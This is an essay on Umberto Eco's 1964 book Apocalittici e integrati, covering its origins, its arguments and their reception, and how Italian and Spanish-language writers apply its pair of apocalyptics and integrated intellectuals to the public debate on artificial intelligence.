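# "Apocalittici e integrati": Umberto Eco's 1964 pair and its use in the debate on AI

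## Eco's 1964 book and the two figures in its title

Umberto Eco's *Apocalittici e integrati* (1964) is a collection of essays on mass culture, including comics, television, pop songs and popular novels. Its title, literally "apocalyptics and integrated ones", names two kinds of intellectual. An apocalyptic intellectual sees mass culture as the ruin of true culture and stands apart from it. An integrated intellectual welcomes mass culture, or works in it, without asking who makes it and for what purpose. Italian and Spanish speakers have since come to routinely use the two terms for pessimists and optimists about nearly any new medium. Some writers now use them to distinguish people who fear artificial intelligence from people who welcome it.

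In 1964 Eco was thirty-two. He had started out as a scholar of medieval aesthetics and was not yet famous for semiotics (the study of signs and of how people interpret them) or for novels such as *The Name of the Rose*. Two books had already drawn attention to him in Italy. *Opera aperta* ("The Open Work", 1962) dealt with avant-garde literature and music, and *Diario minimo* (1963) collected parodies. Altamura, Stefanelli and colleagues recall in *Umberto Eco il giocoliere dell'intelligenza* that in one of these parodies an apocalyptic critic analyses the Greece of Pericles as a mass society. Eco also worked as an editor at the publisher Bompiani. Capozzi writes in *Eco's Prophetic Vision of Mass Culture* that Eco was among the strongest promoters of Gruppo 63, a circle of experimental writers. He therefore came to write about Superman from a background in difficult art.

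Mass culture meant culture produced by an industry and spread through the press, radio, cinema, television, comics and records. In 1964 Italian television was ten years old. Codeluppi (2024) writes in *Pochi apocalittici e molti integrati* that Italian academics still considered mass culture minor compared with philosophy, literature and theatre. Writers abroad had already been studying it: Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno in the 1940s, Marshall McLuhan in 1951 and Roland Barthes in 1957. Eco wanted to take stock of a debate he considered already mature, and did not think he was saying anything new. The fuss that followed came largely from Italians who had been unaware of the debate.

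### How the book got its title

Eco needed publications to compete for a university chair in the "pedagogy and psychology of mass communications", so he compiled the book from everything he had written on the subject. The Superman essay went back to a symposium in Rome on myth and images, where he had put a stack of his own comics in front of theologians and philosophers. A long survey he had drafted for a 1963 issue of the journal *De Homine* became the first chapter, and newspaper articles filled the last section. Eco did not get the chair, but accounts differ on why. He recalled that the post went unfilled because no candidate was a psychologist, a media scholar and an educationist all at once. Belpoliti (2014), in *Fortuna e storia di un titolo*, says Eco failed to win it, while Boglione (2019), in *Revisitando Apocalípticos e integrados de Umberto Eco*, writes that the chair was never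 created.

Eco first proposed to call the book *Psychology and Pedagogy of Mass Communications*. Valentino Bompiani, the head of the publishing house, told him he was mad. Eco then offered *The Problem of Mass Culture*, which Bompiani found laughable. Bompiani leafed through the typescript to the last section, which contained the newspaper articles and was headed "Apocalittici e integrati", and announced that he had found the title. Eco protested that it had nothing to do with the rest of the book and that he had not developed the theme enough. Bompiani told him to develop it. Eco told this story in 1977 for a reissue, and added that the apocalyptics were quite right about how the industry packaged books.

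Eco therefore wrote the preface, a full essay in its own right, in a hurry and left the chapters as they were. Boglione quotes him as saying, half a century later, that he had "always hated" the book because it had been put together by accident.

Most of those chapters are close studies of particular products. Eco analyzes the newspaper strip *Steve Canyon* panel by panel. He asks why Superman, who could end hunger, spends his powers on catching bank robbers and putting on charity shows. He finds part of the answer in the plots, because a hero who changed the world would also age, and the publisher needs him to stay the same every week. Eco is warmer about Charles Schulz's *Peanuts*, which he reads as a comedy in which small children suffer the neuroses of adults in an industrial society. He also includes a long theoretical essay on kitsch, which he approaches through the linguistics of Roman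 Jakobson, and essays on stock characters in fiction, pop songs, recorded music, and television and its audience.

Little of the book depends on the pair in its title. In Eco's *Apocalípticos e integrados* (1984), the seventh printing of the Spanish edition, the preface runs from page 11 to page 38, and the last essay starts on page 383. Codeluppi says that the book is substantially not about the opposition in its title. That is slightly too strong, since the first chapter sets out the case against mass culture and then the case for it, which is the same dispute without the two names. But the essays from the one on kitsch onwards can be read without reference to the pair.

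### The apocalyptic and the integrated

In the first sentence of the preface, reprinted in the University of Bari volume by Altamura and colleagues, Eco calls it "profoundly unjust" to force human attitudes, with all their variety and shades, under "two generic and polemical concepts" like those in his title. He excuses the pair by saying that a book's title has its own requirements, and that an author who wants to explain what he is trying not to do finds it convenient to exaggerate the alternatives. He complains that both camps use fetish concepts, his term for catch-all labels such as "mass man" or "culture industry" that provoke a reaction and stop analysis. But he admits that his own labels for the two camps are no less generic, and calls his polemic ungenerous but indispensable. Eco's warning about the pair is in the preface, but most people encounter the pair as a title.

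Eco presents the apocalyptic's position as an inference. If culture is an aristocratic matter, the jealous and solitary cultivation of an inner life that refines itself against the vulgarity of the crowd, then a culture that everyone shares, and that producers tailor to suit everyone, is a monstrous contradiction. (Eco quotes Heraclitus here, for whom one reader was worth a hundred thousand and the crowd nothing.) For the apocalyptic, mass culture is therefore "anti-culture". Because it arises just as the masses become the most visible fact of social life, the apocalyptic cannot treat it as a passing lapse and sees it as a fall from which there is no recovery. The cultivated person, a last survivor of prehistory on the way to extinction, can only bear witness to the end of a kind of culture, in the language of the Apocalypse.

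The integrated intellectual starts from the same facts and is delighted. Television, newspapers, radio, cinema, comics, popular novels and *Reader's Digest* now put cultural goods within everyone's reach and make them easy to absorb, so the integrated intellectual concludes that culture is at last expanding. Eco writes that this intellectual does not ask whether popular culture rises from below or whether someone packages it from above for defenceless consumers.

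In Eco's portrait, apocalyptics live by producing theories of decadence, while the integrated seldom theorise and instead make programmes, magazines and songs and send them out daily. Eco says that readers find the apocalyptic view in texts *about* mass culture, but get their picture of integration from the texts *of* mass culture. The integrated are much harder to quote because what Eco describes is closer to a habit than a school of thought.

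Eco adds that apocalyptic books sell, some of them as paperbacks in station kiosks, and that they may be the most sophisticated product offered to the mass public. If so, he suggests, "apocalyptic" and "integrated" would be complementary adjectives that could both describe the same producers of a "popular critique of popular culture". Later users of the formula have mostly taken the words as nouns that name two groups of people.

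Eco's named opponents were mainly apocalyptics, because only they wrote treatises. His chief target was the Italian critic Elémire Zolla, whose *L'eclissi dell'intellettuale* ("The Eclipse of the Intellectual", 1959) had appeared in the same Bompiani series as Eco's own books. Eco rejected the whole book but credited it with opening the discussion of mass culture in Italy, if only in the negative. In the preface, he criticized Horkheimer and Adorno, the leading figures of the Frankfurt School of social theory, and traced their contempt for "the mass" to a circle of German philosophers around Bruno Bauer in the 1840s. He also examined Günther Anders, a German philosopher who held that television turns the world into a phantom and so blocks any critical response. Another target, discussed in the essay on kitsch, was the American critic Dwight Macdonald, who had attacked what he called Midcult,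 a middlebrow culture that takes over the discoveries of the avant-garde and makes them banal enough to consume.

Eco argues against both figures in the preface and first chapter, but of the two, he thanks only the apocalyptics. He closes the preface by dedicating the book to them. In the English version that Capozzi quotes, he says that without their "unjust, biased, neurotic, desperate censures" he could never have worked out three quarters of his ideas.

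### The reviewers of 1964

The book's attention to comics shocked the press, which ran headlines saying that Mandrake the magician had entered the university and that comics had blue blood too. Comics filled less than a quarter of the book, according to a survey of these reviews from the 1977 reissue, which also opens the Portuguese edition, Eco's *Apocalípticos e Integrados* (2015).

The critic Pietro Citati, writing in the daily *Il Giorno*, found the book witty but worrying. He complained that Eco cited Husserl and Kant needlessly, as though apologising for a humble subject, and that Eco's method assumed Plato and Elvis Presley belong to history in the same way. He predicted that if such ideals won, most Italian intellectuals would be producing films, songs and comics within a few years. The survey accepts the charge about Plato and Elvis, and answers the prediction by pointing out that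 in 1964 Italo Calvino was already writing songs and Pier Paolo Pasolini was making films.

The poet Eugenio Montale was calmer and gloomier. In the *Corriere della Sera*, he agreed with Eco that the mass media exist and that people have to bend them to human ends. He then asked what human ends are, and wrote that on this question we are sailing in the dark. He expected the cold war for and against the media to look meaningless within a few decades, since no social revolution would change the technical face of the world.

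On the left, Vittorio Spinazzola reviewed the book for *Vie Nuove*, the Communist Party's weekly. He thought the selection haphazard and the theory weak, and complained that Eco wavered between plain description and the large economic and ideological questions behind what he described, but he still judged the book a pioneering work. Mario Spinella, in *Rinascita*, also found the economics lacking but called the book the best thing yet written on the subject. Belpoliti describes the communist press as somewhat more favourable than the rest. That seems fair, except for *L'Unità*, where Michele Rago accused Eco of superficiality and conjuring tricks.

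Reviewers also kept asking which of the two Eco was, and they gave every possible answer. Walter Pedullà, in the socialist *Avanti!*, saw him as a third force between the camps, a realist who makes concessions so as not to lose everything, and compared the book to a splendid memorandum from Yalta. Much later, in *Eco and popular culture*, Bouchard says that he was neither, but she calls the view of popular art in his work of this period very "apocalyptic" because he keeps finding conservative ideology in such art. Eco commented that perhaps his critics needed a yes or a no, as if mass culture had contaminated them.

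The 1977 survey describes the title as a slogan that people still used, often without remembering where it came from. In a note for the 1974 reprint, Eco had already observed that Herbert Marcuse and Marshall McLuhan, the two theorists then at the centre of debate, only appeared to fit the "by now traditional" dichotomy.

### Why Spanish has the formula and English does not

Eco did not regard the book as a unified work and preferred to license translations of single essays. In Spanish, however, Editorial Lumen published it as *Apocalípticos e integrados* in 1968, in Andrés Boglar's translation, keeping the title and opening with the preface. Lumen had printed it seven times by 1984. The contents of the 1984 printing include no section called "Apocalípticos e integrados", so its readers had Eco's justification of the title but not the newspaper articles from which Bompiani had taken it.

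The book did especially well in Latin America. Eco said that it was one of his best-known works there, and Boglione reports that communication students in Uruguay still count it among their works of reference. Later writers also kept using its two terms. In *Neoapocalípticos y neointegrados*, Salmerón Infante (2017) built two new terms on Eco's and could expect Spanish readers to understand them. In the Italian press, fifty years after the book appeared, Belpoliti named the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa as a current example of the apocalyptics and the television executive Carlo Freccero as one of the integrated.

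The book appeared in English in pieces, and mostly late. The Superman essay was translated early, the kitsch essay was included in the English *Open Work* in 1989, and the preface appeared only in 1994, in *Apocalypse Postponed*, a selection by Robert Lumley. That volume also contains the *Peanuts* essay and journalism from the decades after 1964 on Orwell, Fellini, private radio and Chinese comics. Bouchard remarks that Eco's writings on culture are hard to track in English because so many translations are incomplete or mix several Italian originals.

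The thirty-year delay in translation would probably have been enough to keep the pair out of common use in English, but the wording can't have helped. Italian and Spanish easily turn adjectives into plural nouns. In English, "the integrated" suggests circuits or schools, which may be why the chapter in *Apocalypse Postponed* adds a noun and is called "Apocalyptic and Integrated Intellectuals". The book's English title omits the second figure. González (2024) looked back at Eco's book after sixty years in *El eterno retorno del apocalipsis*, but the English version of his title had to call the book *Apocalypse Postponed*, which leaves out the pair he was writing about.

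## Eco's case against both figures, and the replies to it

The fetish concept Eco examines most closely in the preface is "culture industry". The pairing makes readers recoil before they know which product the critic means, because "culture" suggests a private meeting of minds and "industry" suggests an assembly line.

Eco's remedy is to trace the history behind the phrase. A medieval illuminator made a book of hours for one patron. Once printers could carve a page in wood and run off copies, Bibles became cheaper and reached more people, and artists adapted the drawings to a less literate public. In the sixteenth century, pedlars sold badly printed tales of chivalry and murder at fairs, under titles that advertised the thrills. Newspapers followed, with a fixed number of pages to fill every day, however much or little there was to say. Eco says the culture industry was then fully in place,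 as a system of constraints on anyone who wants to reach other people. He adds that critics who reject it must, to be consistent, also blame the printing press and political equality. That inference is too quick, since someone could object to the constraints of television and be content with those of the book. But the history shows that the general term explains little, because price, audience and schedule each changed the product in a different way.

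Eco thinks the idea of "mass man" does similar damage, because a critic who thinks he already knows what the consumer is like has no reason to find out. His example is Günther Anders, who visited a television exhibition and saw an actor performing a sketch alongside seven simultaneous broadcast images of him. Anders found it frightening that this no longer frightened anyone. Eco asks what the actor was saying. He might have been hosting a quiz, or introducing the live coverage from Dallas of the transfer of Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's alleged assassin, whom Jack Ruby shot on camera. Ruby's lawyers kept rejecting jurors who had seen the broadcast, because they expected them to have fixed ideas about the facts. Television had evidently not turned the world into a phantom for those viewers. This is probably Eco's best argument against the apocalyptics, because it bears on whether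 their claim is true. But it relies on a single, very unusual broadcast, and Anders could have replied that it was weak evidence about an ordinary evening's viewing.

Eco admitted that he was fighting labels with labels of the same kind, and his own later had the effect he complained of. Abruzzese argues in *Essere apocalittici e integrati* (2014) that the pair became a stereotype that rewards sensible people for standing in the middle, integrating and opposing with equally good judgment. Abruzzese found this falsely neutral and proposed a deliberately paradoxical correction: being apocalyptic and integrated at once. González attributes nearly the same aim to Eco himself. Eco's suggestion that the two words might be adjectives for the same people gives that reading some support, but he spends far more of the preface attacking the two positions than combining them.

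### Consolation and the scholar of Salamanca

Eco also says that apocalyptic writing consoles its readers by letting them glimpse, behind the catastrophe, a community of "supermen" who rise above the average, if only by rejecting it. At its smallest, this community is just the writer and the reader, the only two who have understood. Eco admits that he chose the word maliciously. The Marxist thinker Antonio Gramsci had suggested that the real model for Nietzsche's superman was the hero of serial fiction, such as the Count of Monte Cristo. Eco adds the Superman of the comics, who will never park illegally or start a revolution.

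Eco compares the apocalyptic critic to the Superman comic to show that both leave the existing order alone. Superman has unlimited power but does not use it to change that order, while the critic responds with refusal and silence and does not believe any action could change it. Eco can therefore treat apocalyptic books as a refined product of the mass culture they attack.

Eco credits Anders for also campaigning against the atomic bomb, because the campaign aimed to change something. He reports that another apocalyptic critic had accused Anders of squalid demagoguery for it. Later users of the pair tend to miss this exception. Eco objected to warnings that left their readers nothing to do except feel superior, so warning of a catastrophe, even a nuclear one, did not by itself make someone an apocalyptic in his sense.

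Eco makes the argument about status in a fable near the end of the book. He credits the fable to Milo Temesvar, a fictitious author of a fictitious work called *The Pathmos Sellers*. Patmos is the island where, by tradition, John wrote the Book of Revelation, so the title suggests people who sell apocalypses. González thinks Eco invented Temesvar to avoid confronting particular intellectuals. This is a little odd, since Eco freely names Zolla and Anders elsewhere.

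In the fable, a learned man of Salamanca hears that America has been discovered, which suddenly makes his learning out of date. He can study the new facts as a beginner, or he can concede that America exists and teach that it will bring grave harm to humanity. If he teaches this, he becomes an expert on what the discovery will lead to, and thousands of disciples gather round him again.

Both arguments explain why someone might hold a view without showing that the view is false. A writer who flatters readers may be right about television, and a scholar who badly needs a new subject may have found a real one. The fable is an awkward choice here because the people who already lived in America did suffer grave harm after its discovery. It does give readers a fair reason to ask for better evidence when a speaker's standing depends on the answer. That applies at least as much to people who make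 a living from the new medium.

### The case against the integrated

Eco says less about the integrated than about the apocalyptics, but he judges them more harshly. He calls their optimistic ideology "profoundly false and in bad faith" and thanks the apocalyptics for saying so. In his view, the integrated take over the fetish concept of "the mass" and treat it as good instead of bad. By producing for the mass and planning its education, they help turn people into a mass.

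Eco also rejects the idea that wider circulation is good in itself. The masses had entered public life, he argues, but their ways of having fun, thinking and imagining came from above, through the media, in the code of the ruling class. Workers therefore consumed middle-class models and took them for their own expression.

Eco's case against the integrated has a weak point in its treatment of audiences. He wants to judge producers by their intentions and by how they build their messages. He grants that audiences may be more resilient than their manipulators think, and may use a message in ways nobody intended, but he calls this "another problem". Against the apocalyptics, though, he had insisted on studying how people really consume these products, so he can't easily set reception aside when it might help the integrated.

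His essay on pop songs is more convincing because it works from an actual product. The extracts that Altamura and colleagues reprint include his account of "Datemi un martello" ("Give me a hammer"), a hit for the teenage star Rita Pavone. The original was an American political song by Pete Seeger in which, on Eco's reading, the singer wants the judge's hammer to warn of a danger. Pavone wants one to hit the girl who is getting all the boys' attention and the couples dancing close together with the lights low, and to smash the telephone before her mother can call her home. Her version keeps the energy of a protest but drops what the protest was about. Eco still defends pop songs as an occasional escape, which he thinks every healthy society has provided. He objects only when a moment of rest becomes the norm and replaces all other intellectual experience.

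### Eco's replacement question

In the chapter on levels of culture, Eco asks what cultural action could make the mass media carry cultural values, rather than whether mass culture is good or bad, because industrial society has made the media impossible to remove. In the preface, he draws a comparison with factory machinery. He says the useful response to industrial machines was to ask in what circumstances the production cycle reduced people to parts of the system, and how they could be free in relation to the machine, not how to get back to nature. He takes as his motto Marx's statement that if circumstances form human beings, then people must make the circumstances human.

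Eco's best-known example is a kitchen table. City people felt sorry for the villagers of the Ossola valley, in the Italian Alps, because antique dealers had replaced their solid old wooden tables and bread chests with furniture in aluminium and formica, a plastic laminate. Eco agrees that the new furniture is squalid and crudely cheerful. But he points out that it can be washed, which makes hygiene possible in houses where the old wood was heavy and worm-eaten and had never educated anyone's taste. City people admire the old table because they have learned to see such things as valuable antiques. Eco says that without formica, it would have remained a miserable example of everyday poverty.

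The example works well against nostalgia. The people who notice the loss are mostly those who never had to scrub the table, and pitying the villagers assumes that they once enjoyed what the visitor enjoys now. For the table, the replacement question would be how to make cheap, washable furniture that also looks good, since nobody in the valley will take the old wood back.

But dealers took away furniture that city buyers prized and left formica in its place, and Eco doesn't ask what the villagers got for the furniture or whether they knew what it was worth. He accuses the integrated of a similar omission, saying they never ask who supplies the goods and for whose profit.

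### Pinto's objections

The philosopher Pinto (2025), in *Quel genere di macchine che possono esplodere*, quotes the table passage in full and makes fun of it. She suggests that we would also have to pity the villagers for a taste too uneducated to tell a unique piece from a poor farmhouse table, as people today might fail to tell an Alvar Aalto armchair from its chipboard copy. Her main objection is to Eco's treatment of technology. He calls the media "undifferentiated instruments" of different cultural policies, which makes them neutral tools that good people can put to good use. Pinto says he demands close knowledge of how each medium works but never asks whether its workings might be incompatible with the progress he wants from it.

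Eco partly answers this. In his history of printing, the tool is not neutral, since cheap copies changed the drawings and the daily deadline changed what a newspaper prints. He also says that the whole system has changed what "culture" means, so that no untouched high culture survives outside it. These passages are hard to reconcile with "undifferentiated instruments", and they are the stronger part of his argument. But Eco gives no way to recognise a technology that no policy could redirect, and he seems to assume that no such technology exists.

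Pinto presses this point with a passage about computers. Eco had accepted in 1964 that logical inference no longer set human beings apart, because any good "electronic brain" could do it. He held that they were still distinguished by their power to build such machines and to pose new problems about their use. Pinto replies that the human claim to command machines had traditionally rested on the superiority in logic that Eco was giving up, and that machines choose more reliably in complex situations anyway. The first objection is strong, because Eco never says what the claim rests on instead. The second is weaker, since a machine may be better at choosing the means to an end without having any right to choose the end.

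Pinto also accuses Eco of elitism. He attacks the apocalyptics as a caste, then calls for a wise cultural policy or, "better", a wise policy "of the men of culture". Intellectuals would then manage culture instead of mourning it. Pinto adds in a footnote that Eco attended the Davos forum in 2000 alongside company heads and heads of state. Here she uses Eco's own Salamanca argument against him, and it has the same limits.

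Eco had partly conceded the charge of elitism long before. In a note of 1974, he called his earlier picture of cultural workers as "functionaries of humanity" dated and possibly naive. He preferred a "guerrilla of reception", in which people contest messages as they read them, or alternative sources of information. In 1977 he partly took this back. Reform from inside looked less foolish to him than it had in 1974, because journalists had won some democratic control over editors and owners, and independent radio stations had found a new way to use the medium. Some elitism remains, since in González's description of the guerrilla, intellectuals would still teach everyone else how the media deceive them.

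### Eco's remarks of 2014 and 2015

In June 2015 the University of Turin gave Eco an honorary doctorate in communication and media culture. According to *Umberto Eco and Abulafia's Revenge*, an essay from 2026, he then told the press that the tragedy of the internet was that it had "promoted the village idiot as the bearer of truth". He wanted serious newspapers to devote several pages of every issue to refuting what people had said online the day before. Many dismissed this as the complaint of an old man who was out of touch, but such complaints became common after 2016.

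Eco had said much the same a year earlier and explained more of his reasoning. In an interview with Panosetti (2014), in *Apocalittico sarà lei* (roughly "Apocalyptic yourself"), he described culture as a constant alternation between speaking freely and facing criticism for what one has said. He thought the web had made an idol of speaking freely. If he wanted to be nasty, "or apocalyptic", he said, he could call this the triumph of giving the floor to the idiot. He didn't object to idiots speaking, or even teaching at universities, as long as other people could answer them.

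The joke reflects a real change of mind. In 1964 Eco had argued that accumulating information could, for some people, turn into education, and in 1974 he still expected that more information, however disorderly, would have unforeseen results, including revolt. By 2014 he saw the quantity as the problem. He told Panosetti that there was again an elite, which used computers critically, and a mass, which was subordinate because it had received too much knowledge in no order. This also brought back the idea of the mass as a single undivided thing, and "the village idiot" is hardly a more careful concept than "mass man". Eco offered no study of what people did online. As a celebrated professor and newspaper columnist who regretted the weakening of editors, he also rather resembled the scholar of Salamanca, although that has no bearing on whether he was right.

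Panosetti calls Eco apocalyptic "but only half", which seems about right. He sounded like the people he had attacked, and some of his reasoning had the faults he had found in theirs. But he never proposed withdrawal. He agreed that people could use the internet to cultivate collective memory, was encouraged by festivals where the public paid to hear lectures on Plato, and wanted newspapers to run fact-checking pages. Those pages are an answer to the question he had asked in 1964, though they would mainly reach people who still read newspapers.

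## How Italian and Spanish-language writers apply the pair to AI

Writers who apply Eco's pair to AI usually sort the reactions to it into apocalyptic and integrated, show that each camp exaggerates, and then take a position somewhere between them. Mangano (2026), in *A.I. Apocalittici & Integrati*, an essay for the Italian cultural magazine *doppiozero*, recalls that people did the same with the computer, the mobile phone, the e-book and the internet. Each time, some people mourned what had gone while others were fascinated by the new world ahead. Mangano adds that people sort reactions this way even when the innovation is small or not new.

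Mangano notes that Eco himself was the first to be treated as if he had to support one of two football teams. Mangiapane recounts that after Eco's remark about the internet and the village idiot, critics accused him of the same elitist, apocalyptic attitude he had criticised in the 1960s.

In *Apocalittici o integrati?*, Galofaro (2024) traces the habit to a myth that Eco used in his survey of mass culture. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth invents writing and offers it to the pharaoh, who objects that it will weaken people's memory. Galofaro, a semiotician who took his doctorate with Eco, thinks people still retell the myth and have applied it to gazettes, radio, television, video games, the internet, the mobile phone and ChatGPT. Some retellings look like research, such as studies of how much time young people spend on the new device instead of older activities.

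In a Spanish-language blog post, *Apocalypse Now. Los sapiens contra la tecnología*, the media scholar Carlos Scolari (2026) gives a longer version of this history. He discusses a book by Marcos Alonso on "artefactophobia", a prejudice against artificial things that Alonso traces from Plato through Heidegger to the Unabomber. Alonso complains that philosophers of technology tell intellectuals what they want to hear, including that intellectuals are superior, a complaint very close to what Eco said about consolation.

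Such histories show that the alarm is not new. They are much weaker evidence about AI, because a list of past fears shows only how people react to inventions. To find out whether the pharaoh was right, for example, someone would have to study what writing did to memory.

### The pair as a plain label

The simplest use of the pair is to name two opposing camps, without any of Eco's argument. By July 2026 the legal section of *Il Sole 24 Ore*, Italy's main business daily, had run an article on AI and civil liability with "tra apocalittici e integrati" ("between apocalyptics and integrated") in its headline. The news aggregator Zazoom lists the article on its page *L'intelligenza apocalittica e il dibattito pubblico* (2026). The article dealt with a package of 10 June covering matters that the European Union's AI Act had largely left to national law. Eco's apocalyptics had no theory of liability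 for damage caused by machines, and the headline uses the phrase only to mean "two opposite views", a meaning Italian readers would recognise.

Vincenzo Vita, writing more thoughtfully in Blitz Quotidiano, compares the arrival of AI with that of television, and then with the moment when printing ended the monasteries' control of knowledge. He remarks that we always seem to be stuck at Eco's opposition between apocalyptics and integrated, and that there is some truth in this. But he also thinks it legitimate to ask about the risks, and here he compares AI with the splitting of the atom. That comparison doesn't really fit with the others, because television and printing affect people by changing what they know and think, while a nuclear bomb can kill people who have never heard of it.

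The article that Zazoom excerpts, published in the online newspaper *Linkiesta* on 8 July 2026, applies the label "apocalyptic" to the machine instead of the critic. Its title means "Apocalyptic intelligence and public debate". It opens with *Civiltà delle macchine* ("Civilisation of machines"), a magazine that the industrial group Finmeccanica founded in 1953 to bring the humanities and technology into conversation. The article's summary leaves open whether AI will achieve extraordinary productivity or bring us closer to the end of humanity. Eco used "apocalyptic" for a person who mourned high culture, but a reader who meets the word in this setting could easily suppose that he meant someone who expects the world to end.

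Another Linkiesta article, *L'intelligenza artificiale non ha bisogno di un'anima per cambiare il mondo*, keeps the two camps but replaces the second label. Its introduction describes a debate that swings between "messianic" enthusiasm and "apocalyptic" fear, and says the question that really matters is how to govern such a powerful tool. "Messianic" is arguably a better opposite to "apocalyptic", since both describe prophecies, while Eco's integrated intellectual seldom prophesied and was mainly occupied with making programmes.

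### "Neither apocalyptic nor integrated"

An essay in Telos, the magazine of the Fundación Telefónica in Spain, published no earlier than mid-2023, is the clearest example of a writer claiming to stand in the middle. The essayist credits Eco with grouping humanity's attitudes to technological change in culture and the media, and says that his categories are still useful for classifying positions, although the object has changed from the mass media to AI, machine learning and robotics.

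Most of the essay then lists useful machines, such as a pram that drives and rocks itself and robots that carry medicines in a Chicago hospital, making an estimated 1,800 deliveries a month. Researchers in Sydney and Boston have used neural networks to look for signs of Parkinson's disease in the blood before symptoms appear. The essayist concedes in a single sentence that AI may widen social divides, spread disinformation, call emotional ties into question and make jobs obsolete, then says that it can also do the opposite. The essayist concludes that black and white blur in revolutionary times, that grey is one of the colours that best define critical thinking, and that if there is no turning back, people should at least take part.

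This grey position is fairly close to the integrated one. The essayist lists the benefits at length and the harms in passing, and recommends joining in, as Eco's integrated intellectual had already done. The essay is about jobs, schools and health. It does not discuss AI risk in the sense of large-scale harm up to human extinction, but it ends with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that technology might make human beings irrelevant.

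Galofaro heard the same claim at a discussion on AI that the rector of his university held among colleagues from different disciplines. Everyone who spoke cited *Apocalittici e integrati* as a model of the balanced attitude to new technology. Galofaro distrusts this balance. He borrows Roland Barthes's term "neither-norism" for the habit of pretending to weigh two sides to avoid choosing between them. His example is someone who refuses to choose between vulgar white chocolate and aristocratic dark chocolate and ends up making milk chocolate compulsory.

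He supports this with two slogans from Italian history. The socialists' "neither support nor sabotage" in the First World War came to mean support after the defeat at Caporetto. In the 1970s, "neither with the State nor with the Red Brigades", the left-wing terrorist group, meant siding with the State. He concludes that "neither with the goose quill nor with ChatGPT" means siding with ChatGPT. In practice, he says, people let the machine produce cheap leaflets and write code, while human workers increasingly check its output. Productivity and profits rise, without guaranteeing anyone more energy for creative work.

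The argument is convincing where one side wins if nobody acts. Companies were adopting AI anyway, so a call for balance that proposes no rule lets them continue. The argument is less convincing against a middle position that sets specific rules. A school that allows chatbots for some assignments and bans them for others, for example, has made a choice that both camps could object to. Galofaro also says that Eco's place in an intellectual aristocracy kept him from becoming integrated himself, while the readings of his book that now prevail are integrated.

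### The apocalyptic-integrated

Andrea Attilio Grilli, who teaches information security at the University of Macerata, combines Eco's two types in one person in *L’apocalittico-integrato teme l’IA, la usa e rimpiange l’Olivetti 22* (InOltre, 17 November 2026). The headline describes someone who fears AI, uses it and misses an old Olivetti typewriter. Grilli moves from big data to *Dune* and *The Matrix*, two science-fiction stories with a history of war between humans and machines. He asks what people hand over to the tools they have invented, and he wants Europe to decide what role to give AI and which rights to protect.

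Eco and Abruzzese had already combined "apocalyptic" and "integrated", but Eco's example of someone who was both was a producer who sold the masses a critique of mass culture. Grilli's is an ordinary user with mixed feelings, a description that probably fits many more people. This isn't much of a paradox, since someone can use a chatbot every day and think that its successors may be dangerous, just as a driver can worry about exhaust fumes. Missing a typewriter is a separate feeling, which people who fear AI need not share.

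### Mangano's Terminator and parrot

Mangano goes furthest in applying Eco's arguments, and not only his labels, to AI. (He also points out that *Apocalittici & Integrati* has the initials A.I.) He complains that nobody can get out of the dichotomy. He thinks AI could transform news, schools, languages, art, washing machines and central heating, and he would call it a fairly exact equivalent of Pandora's box, except that people would then accuse him of being apocalyptic. He therefore goes back to what Eco meant, and finds that the dispute has moved from who could enjoy culture and how, in 1964, to intelligence, which people had thought was theirs alone. The main sign of intelligence in machines is that they now handle language.

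Mangano then sorts the reactions. His apocalyptics include people who hold that a parrot with enough speeches in its memory could fool us in conversation. This is a version of "stochastic parrot", a critics' term implying that a language model recombines text without understanding it. His integrated are people who think that the machines' ability to act makes them similar to us, different but not inferior. They like to cite enormous numbers of neurons, operations per second and petabytes, which remind Mangano of Scrooge McDuck's fortune. Later in the essay he adds another apocalyptic, for whom the future has the face of a Terminator, the killer robot of the films.

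The two apocalyptics disagree about what the machine is. One sees a parrot and the other a Terminator, and if the machine will never be more than a parrot, there is little reason to expect a Terminator. Mangano groups them because he thinks both defend the superiority of the human species, and so console themselves much as Eco said the readers of apocalyptic books did. He also says that neither questions the unwritten rules people have developed over thousands of years for living with other people, plants, animals, objects and machines. In his example, HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, replaces the family cat without changing the idea of the family.

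The charge applies better to people who see AI as a parrot than to those who see it as a Terminator. To say that a program only repeats what it has heard is to claim something special for human beings. The fear that machines will overpower us isn't very consoling, since it means we might lose. People who hold that fear may still take some pride in having seen the danger coming, which is closer to what Eco had in mind.

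Mangano proposes semiotics as a way out. He wants to study the cultural products that accompany AI, such as advertisements, images and chat dialogues, and set aside the "black box" and the latest novelty. The analyst can infer from these products how people made them and what culture they belong to. Otherwise, he says, a theory of AI will be a theory of next Thursday, which is what Eco called the theory of mass communications.

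Mangano's approach is faithful to Eco's panel-by-panel reading of *Steve Canyon*, and it could explain why people picture AI as they do. But Mangano wants to start with how people talk about the technology rather than what it does or might do, which leaves out the evidence that could decide between the parrot and the Terminator. In his argument against Anders, Eco instead moved from talk about television to what a particular broadcast had done to its viewers.

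### Who counts as an apocalyptic now

In May 2024 Codeluppi thought that very few apocalyptics, or harsh critics of the media and mass culture, were left. Galofaro agrees that the old kind no longer exists. He writes that the people in the West who now denounce the risks of AI are the same entrepreneurs and scientists who developed it and put it on the market. He finds them so compromised that he suspects a promotional tactic, and concludes that apocalyptic talk may even help the technology it demonises.

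If he is right about who they are, this is a change from 1964, when apocalyptic critics such as Elémire Zolla did not own the media they criticized. Today's prophets would also be integrated, because they work in the industry they warn about. But "the same" is too sweeping, because a person can warn about AI without selling it. Suspicion about motives also has the same limit as Eco's fable of Salamanca, because a warning may be true even if it suits a company.

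Spanish-language writers who discuss the fear that AI will cause human extinction tend to treat it as an old panic. In *La inteligencia artificial según la incomprensión humana*, published in May 2023, a columnist for the Argentine daily La Nación mocked the "natural stupidity" that predicts the end of humanity whenever a technology becomes commonplace. The columnist noted that AI had existed for decades, and that the scandal began only when anyone could use ChatGPT to settle an argument at Sunday lunch.

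López Blanco (2024), in *Manual de supervivencia a la Inteligencia Artificial*, makes the fullest case against the apocalyptic view of AI. He is a specialist in digital regulation who chaired the digitalisation committee of Spain's Chamber of Commerce. His article, written for the magazine *Letras Libres*, gives ten rules for staying calm. The second is not to believe the prophets of the apocalypse, because, he says, their predictions rest on conjecture and the future never turns out as "los apocalípticos" foretell. He advises readers who fear extinction to worry about climate change, nuclear weapons or a meteorite. The last rule lists what he says AI will never do: create from nothing, hold opinions, criticise itself, feel emotions, think abstractly or improvise. He argues that an AI without these abilities can hardly destroy the world.

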